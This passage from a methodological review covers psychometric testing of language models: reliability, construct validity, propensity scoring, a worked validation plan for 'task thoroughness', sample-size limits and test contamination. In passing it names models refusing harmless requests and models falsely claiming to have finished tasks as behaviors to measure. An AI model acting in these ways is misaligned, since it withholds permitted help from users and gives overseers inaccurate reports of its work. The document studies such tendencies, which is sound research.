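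Alternatively, the respondents may hardly differ. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes a "reliability paradox" in laboratory tasks. Psychologists designed many of these tasks to affect everyone in the same way, so they distinguish people poorly. Something similar could happen with models if developers train them toward the same behavior. All 25 models Contreras tested rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average scores below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

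Finally, behavior may depend mostly on the situation. We can divide a model's behavior on one occasion into three parts:

behavior = general tendency + reaction to this situation + random variation.

Suppose these parts account for 10%, 50% and 40% of the variance between models. Behavior in one situation will then correlate at only .10 with behavior in another. If we average five replies in each of 20 situations, the general tendency will account for

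.10 / (.10 + .50/20 + .40/100) = 78%

of the variance in the averages. A perfect questionnaire about the general tendency would correlate at √.78 = .88 with these averages, but at only √.10 = .32 with a single reply. A single task could therefore make even a very good questionnaire look weak.

A study that could separate these explanations would test many models on several tasks for each tendency, in many situations, with repeated runs. It would also include versions of one model trained to differ in the tendency, for example to refuse more or fewer requests. The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation.

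| Explanation | Behavior | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Bad questionnaire | Models differ consistently across tasks and situations | Scores don't follow these differences, even among the specially trained versions |
| Bad behavioral measure | One task disagrees with the others, or with itself when repeated | Scores predict behavior on the other tasks |
| Little variation between models | Ordinary models differ by little more than random variation | Scores follow behavior among the specially trained versions |
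| Behavior set by context | Each model is consistent within a situation, but the ranking changes between situations | General items predict poorly, but items about a particular situation predict behavior in it |

The questionnaire and the tasks should also concern the same behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) pairs two gambling-like tasks with the gambling items of a risk questionnaire, because gambling and investing items predict different behavior in people. But that questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so response bias, which can affect both questionnaires and tasks, might produce a correlation that has nothing to do with risk. Researchers can guard against this by varying the order of the options separately in the questionnaire and the tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does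 this for its questionnaires by presenting the options in both orders.

The number of available models limits any such study. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. By the same calculation, a correlation of .10, like those found in people, would take nearly 800, far more than the number of independently trained models. Researchers could train hundreds of versions of one model instead, but a questionnaire that predicted differences between those versions might not predict differences between models from different developers.

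## What evidence would justify carrying a human test over to models

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what she wants to claim from a score. The table orders five common claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model's answers are stable | The same version of the model gets nearly the same score in new conversations, with reworded items, and with relabeled or reordered options | The score moves by more than an agreed margin when only wording, labels or order change |
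| These models can be ranked | The gaps between models exceed the measurement error, and the order stays the same with balanced keying and on a second set of items | The order depends on the keying, the format or the mix of topics |
| The score predicts deployed behavior | Scores predict behavior on new tasks, and in models from developers that played no part in building the test, better than general capability does | Scores add nothing to a forecast based on capability |
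| The model stands at a given human percentile on the trait | A named norm group took the same items, and the items have about equal loadings and intercepts in people and models | Items work differently in the two groups, and the percentile depends heavily on which items the researcher keeps |
| The model has the human trait | All the evidence above, correct responses to altered items, and changes inside the model that shift its answers and its behavior together | Changing the supposed trait changes the model's self-description but not its behavior, or a simpler process explains every result |

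Every claim requires stable scores, because random error limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. Some published results fail this first requirement. Lin describes GPT models that seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but many of those preferences reversed when other researchers relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Rankings can also depend on the number of questions per subject. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A model that scores 5 percentage points higher than another in law and 20 points lower in chemistry would lead by 1.3 points on average across all 2,066 questions, but trail by 7.5 points if the two subjects were weighted equally.

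### Lin's framework and workflow

Lin's review combines the research traditions of psychometricians, who ask what a score means, and experimenters, who ask whether a manipulation caused an effect. Research on language models often requires both approaches, because a model's answer can be both a measurement and the outcome of an experiment.

In one of Lin's examples, researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model's answers seem to have reflected a change in competitors' prices too, and its simulated customers at first became *more* likely to buy as the price rose. A reliable measure of willingness to buy wouldn't have prevented this. Altering a test item can cause the same problem if the alteration changes more than the researcher intended.

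*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns the framework into six stages: define the goal, validate the instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyze the data, and report only what the evidence supports. How much validation is needed depends on how the model is used. A model that sorts survey comments needs to agree with human coders. A model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce the variation and correlations in people's answers as well as the averages. Anyone who presents a model as an account of human thinking also has to show that its internal processes work as the theory describes.

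Lin's rule for naming constructs is particularly useful. Researchers start with a label for the observed behavior, such as "response-organization tendency". They may write "conscientiousness-analogous" if they can argue for a partial link with the human trait, and "conscientiousness" only after showing measurement equivalence. In Lin's worked example, a study of "LLM selfhood" becomes a study of "self-referential response consistency".

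Lin requires any study that characterizes a model psychologically to provide evidence on the test's internal structure and its relations with other measures. That is reasonable if the researcher uses a trait name, but too strict for a developer who only wants a warning sign.

At the INLG conference in 2024, Löhn and colleagues proposed seven requirements for psychological testing of language models and checked 25 studies against them. They found that the field lacked suitable methods for assessing reliability and construct validity, that nobody knew how much leaked test material affected the results, and that many of the studies couldn't be reproduced. They concluded that researchers should redefine constructs for language models instead of borrowing human ones. Lin is more willing to adapt human constructs, as long as they keep their theoretical role.

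### New constructs or adapted ones?

Some items written for humans make little sense for a machine. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) presents a questionnaire for conversational agents. Its developers wrote most of the items from scratch because statements such as "keeps things neat and tidy" don't transfer, and four experts then helped them cut 127 items to 90. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* instead let models skip items that had no stable equivalent in an AI system, but two models that skip different items have in effect taken different tests.

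Human questionnaires also leave out tendencies that matter in models, such as refusing harmless requests. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find the dimensions along which models differ and build tests around them. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a profile for each version of a model, covering qualities such as calibration (whether its confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to suggestion. They would measure these with newly generated scenarios, so that developers can't train a model on a fixed list of questions.

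Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, go further and change the measurement model. More ability always helps on a capability test, but a respondent can have too much or too little of a propensity. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious respondent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a respondent in between chooses the best option. In simplified form, the probability of success is

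P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − lower limit)) × σ(*a*(upper limit − θ)).

Here θ is the respondent's propensity, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), *a* determines how sharply success drops near the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary item response model for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each item on a written scale from −3 to +3 instead of estimating the limits from a population of test-takers. This makes it possible to test a single model without finding hundreds of others. They then used prompts to push models from six families toward either extreme. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities predicted that behavior better than either did alone. However, differences between unprompted models may be much smaller than these deliberate shifts,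 and the scale depends on the quality of GPT-4.1's ratings.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more rating scales and items for this method. One propensity it covers is a model's tendency to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Accounting for this tendency made a difference on benchmarks where half the questions can't be answered from the passage provided.

One reason to adapt a human construct such as conscientiousness is that psychologists have decades of findings about what it should predict. Another is that a model's score can be given as a human percentile only if people also have the trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters arranges traits much as human judgments do, mainly along a social and an intellectual dimension. The paper suggests using these dimensions to score any text about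 a person, so that researchers could compare the personality a model expresses with an external human reference instead of relying on the model's self-report. This finding supports using human traits to describe a model's text, but because it concerns what the model has learned about people, it doesn't show what the model itself is like.

A human questionnaire may also give poor results because of its format. Lin cites a study that inferred models' values from their free text and largely recovered the structure predicted by Schwartz's theory of human values, which conventional questionnaires had not recovered. Another study added detailed scenarios to self-descriptions and found sensible relations between traits.

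New constructs don't remove the problem with self-reports. Contreras wrote his questionnaire for language models, but its scores hardly matched people's ratings of the models' behavior. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which a model's ranking of values on a human questionnaire had a median correlation of only .04 with the ranking in its free-text responses to situations. In contrast, Lin reports that an adapted Implicit Association Test, which asks for associations instead of self-descriptions, correlated above .85 with the sentiment of models' later writing. That sentiment was close to what the test measured, so the result may not extend to broader traits. Still, these studies suggest that the choice between self-reports and observed responses may matter more than whether the construct is new or borrowed.

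### Defining conscientiousness for people and models

A validation plan for conscientiousness shows what all this would involve. The scenarios, cut-offs and sample sizes below are illustrative.

The researcher first needs a definition that doesn't require a body or a social life. She might define the construct as the tendency to complete every part of a task and check the result when able to, even if nobody insists on it. The definition includes ability because a model that can't read a spreadsheet isn't careless. Following Lin's rule, she calls the construct "task thoroughness" for now. She also specifies what it must differ from, including general capability and a habit of writing long replies.

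She then writes 24 statements that both people and models can answer, such as "I read a document to the end before I summarize it". Half are reverse-keyed, such as "I sometimes hand in work with a part missing". Lin advises against reusing published items word for word, because models may have memorized them.

Published norms no longer apply once the statements are reworded, so the researcher gives the new statements to 1,000 people along with the Conscientiousness scale of the BFI-2. If people's scores on the two correlate strongly, say above .70, she has some evidence that the new statements still measure the human trait. If the correlation is only .30, she has written a different test, which might still predict what models do but can't place them on a scale of human conscientiousness.

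### Choosing and counting the models

The researcher wants to compare models, so she counts each model as one respondent, no matter how many times it answers. She selects 30 models, three from each of ten developers.

To decide how often each model should take the questionnaire, she can use Lin's suggestion of continuing until the 95% confidence interval for its average score is within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, this takes about

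(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.2)² ≈ 24 runs.

The researcher divides the 24 runs among three wordings and two orders of the answer options, with four runs of each combination, because 24 identical runs would add little reliability. In an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from one repetition to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365. Some repetition is still necessary, even with the temperature set to zero. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which a large model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at that setting.

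This produces 17,280 answers but still only 30 models, and models from the same developer resemble one another. If such siblings correlate at .6, the formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample of

30 / (1 + 2 × .6) ≈ 14.

The next table shows how much the number of independent models matters. The last column assumes that item scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points among models with the same trait level, and that the researcher knows the human figures and each model's trait level exactly.

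| Independent models | Smallest statistically significant correlation | 95% margin of error for an item's intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .63 | ±0.57 |
| 25 | .40 | ±0.33 |
| 50 | .28 | ±0.23 |
| 200 | .14 | ±0.11 |

More runs would not shrink these margins much, because they come from differences between models.

### Structure, single items and altered scenarios

The sample of 1,000 people is large enough for a full factor analysis, but 30 models are far too few for 24 items. The researcher can still check whether the forward- and reverse-keyed averages correlate negatively across models, as they should if models differ mainly in the trait. She can also leave out one developer at a time to see whether a result depends on a single company's models. Contreras's Verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, the similarity between the original factor and the new one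 fell to .61, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

A researcher can test single items by comparing models with people who have the same score on the rest of the questionnaire. With an effective sample of 14, she could reliably detect only very large differences, of more than about half a point, so an item that passes may still favor one group.

Altered scenarios are more informative because they test whether a respondent reacts to the right details. In one scenario, the respondent has summarized nine of ten reports and the deadline is near. A thorough respondent should read the tenth. In an altered version, the client says she no longer needs the tenth report, so even a thorough respondent can stop. In a control version, the client mentions the color of the report's cover, which shouldn't change the response.

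The researcher gives each version to 200 people and keeps only the alterations that at least 80% of them handle as expected. With 200 people, the margin of error is about six points. A model that always chooses the most hard-working option would look thorough in the original scenario but fail the altered one.

### Predicting behavior on held-out tasks

Finally, the researcher gives each model 20 realistic tasks that she didn't use to develop the questionnaire, such as extracting figures from a set of invoices, and runs each task five times. A program counts the parts the model completed and any false claims to have finished. To separate ability from propensity, she also gives the model a second version of each task, with an instruction to complete every part and a warning that someone will check. A model that fails both versions may be unable to do the task, but one that succeeds only on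 the second probably could have done the first too.

A correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior would have to exceed .36 to be significant with 30 independent models, and .53 with an effective sample of 14. The researcher fits her forecast to models from eight developers and tests it on models from the other two, rotating until she has held out each developer once. She also compares the forecast with one based only on a general capability score.

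She can also train versions of one open-weight model to be more or less thorough and check whether their questionnaire scores change along with their behavior.

Suppose the scores are stable and correlate at .60 with results on the held-out tasks, but four items work differently in people and models. The researcher could then recommend the questionnaire for screening models for unfinished work, but she couldn't report that a model is more conscientious than 80% of people.

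### Why frontier models are too few for invariance tests

The human percentile is the hardest claim to support in this plan, because it requires evidence that the items work the same way in people and models. A small sample can easily miss a difference, so a non-significant invariance test with 14 respondents is very weak evidence that none exists. The researcher has to show that any difference is smaller than some tolerance.

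Suppose she allows each item's intercept to differ by up to 0.2 points. Under the same assumptions as in the table, and if the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of confirming this for one item requires

((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 137 independent models.

She would need more to confirm it for all 24 items at once, or to estimate loadings as well. Far fewer developers train frontier models, and each new release partly resembles the last. Developers may also train on text generated by other companies' models, which makes even competitors' models less independent.

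Having too few models also limits simpler analyses. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters for reliable standard errors, and warn that tests on 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Lin suggests using at least about 20 models for multilevel analysis, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptions of those models only.

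One solution is to make claims about particular models and treat the *items* as the sample. A researcher can write hundreds of items about thoroughness and test whether one model outperforms another on items of this kind. She can also take the loadings and intercepts from her human sample and check whether a single model's answers fit them. A poor fit would count against using the human scale for that model. A good fit would be weaker evidence for using it, because a model could imitate human patterns.

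Researchers can use the rating scales of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues without a population of models, but to compare models with people, they would have to show that the ratings also predict people's answers.

### When the human test varies between countries

Many human questionnaires don't work the same way in every country, so there may be no single human scale to compare a model with. The researcher then has to choose a reference group, such as US adults who took the test in English, and limit the comparison to that group.

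Differences between countries also help us judge differences between people and models. Suppose the intercept of one item differs by 0.4 points between Americans and Germans, and by 0.3 points between Americans and language models. The second gap isn't evidence of anything peculiar to models, because it is smaller than a gap between two groups of people. But the item is unsuitable for comparing averages between either pair of groups. If the intercept instead differs by 0.05 points between countries and by 0.8 between people and models, the problem is specific to models.

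Researchers can drop the items that vary between countries, or estimate them separately, and then calculate the model's percentile in several national samples. If the model is at the 40th percentile in one country and the 75th in another, they should report both, because an average of the two would not describe any actual population.

Translation is a further complication because a model can take the test in many languages. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian. When a model's score differs between languages, the translation may be responsible, or the model may behave differently in each language. Giving both versions to bilingual people would help distinguish these explanations. If they answer both alike and the model doesn't, the difference probably comes from the model.

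### How long a validation lasts

A validation can lose its value when models learn the test. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four popular questionnaires. When asked which trait each item measured, the models had an average accuracy score (F1) of .94, compared with about .20 for guessing among five traits. When asked to produce a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for random answers.

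These two results don't prove that the items had leaked, because anyone who understands English can see that "is talkative" concerns extraversion and can choose a high or low answer on request. Asking models to reconstruct an item from its number and the questionnaire's name is a better test of memory. On average, their attempts were no closer to the original wording than a plain definition of the trait (similarity of .31 versus .32). GPT-5 did much better, at .56, and restored the missing keyword in 79% of items. The evidence that models memorized the wording is therefore strong for some and weak for many others.

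New items would solve the problem of memorized wording, but a capable model could still infer what each one measures. This is another reason to check scores against behavior. The researcher in the example could also keep a third of her items secret. If a new model scores as much more thorough on the published items than on the secret ones, and earlier models did not, the published items have probably entered its training data.

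Updates can also make a validation obsolete. Lin calls this "methodological half-life" and cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023, although its name stayed the same. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores were stable for about four months across two versions. Researchers can't tell in advance which scores an update will affect, so they should record the exact version and date and retest each new version.

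Only the models have to repeat the questionnaire and the tasks in a retest, because the human answers and the human controls for the altered scenarios remain usable for years. The tasks may need replacing sooner. Once every model completes all the invoices without a warning, the tasks no longer show differences in thoroughness, and the researcher has to write harder ones. She should give the old and new tasks to the same few models so that she can tell whether a lower score on the new tasks reflects a less thorough model or harder work.
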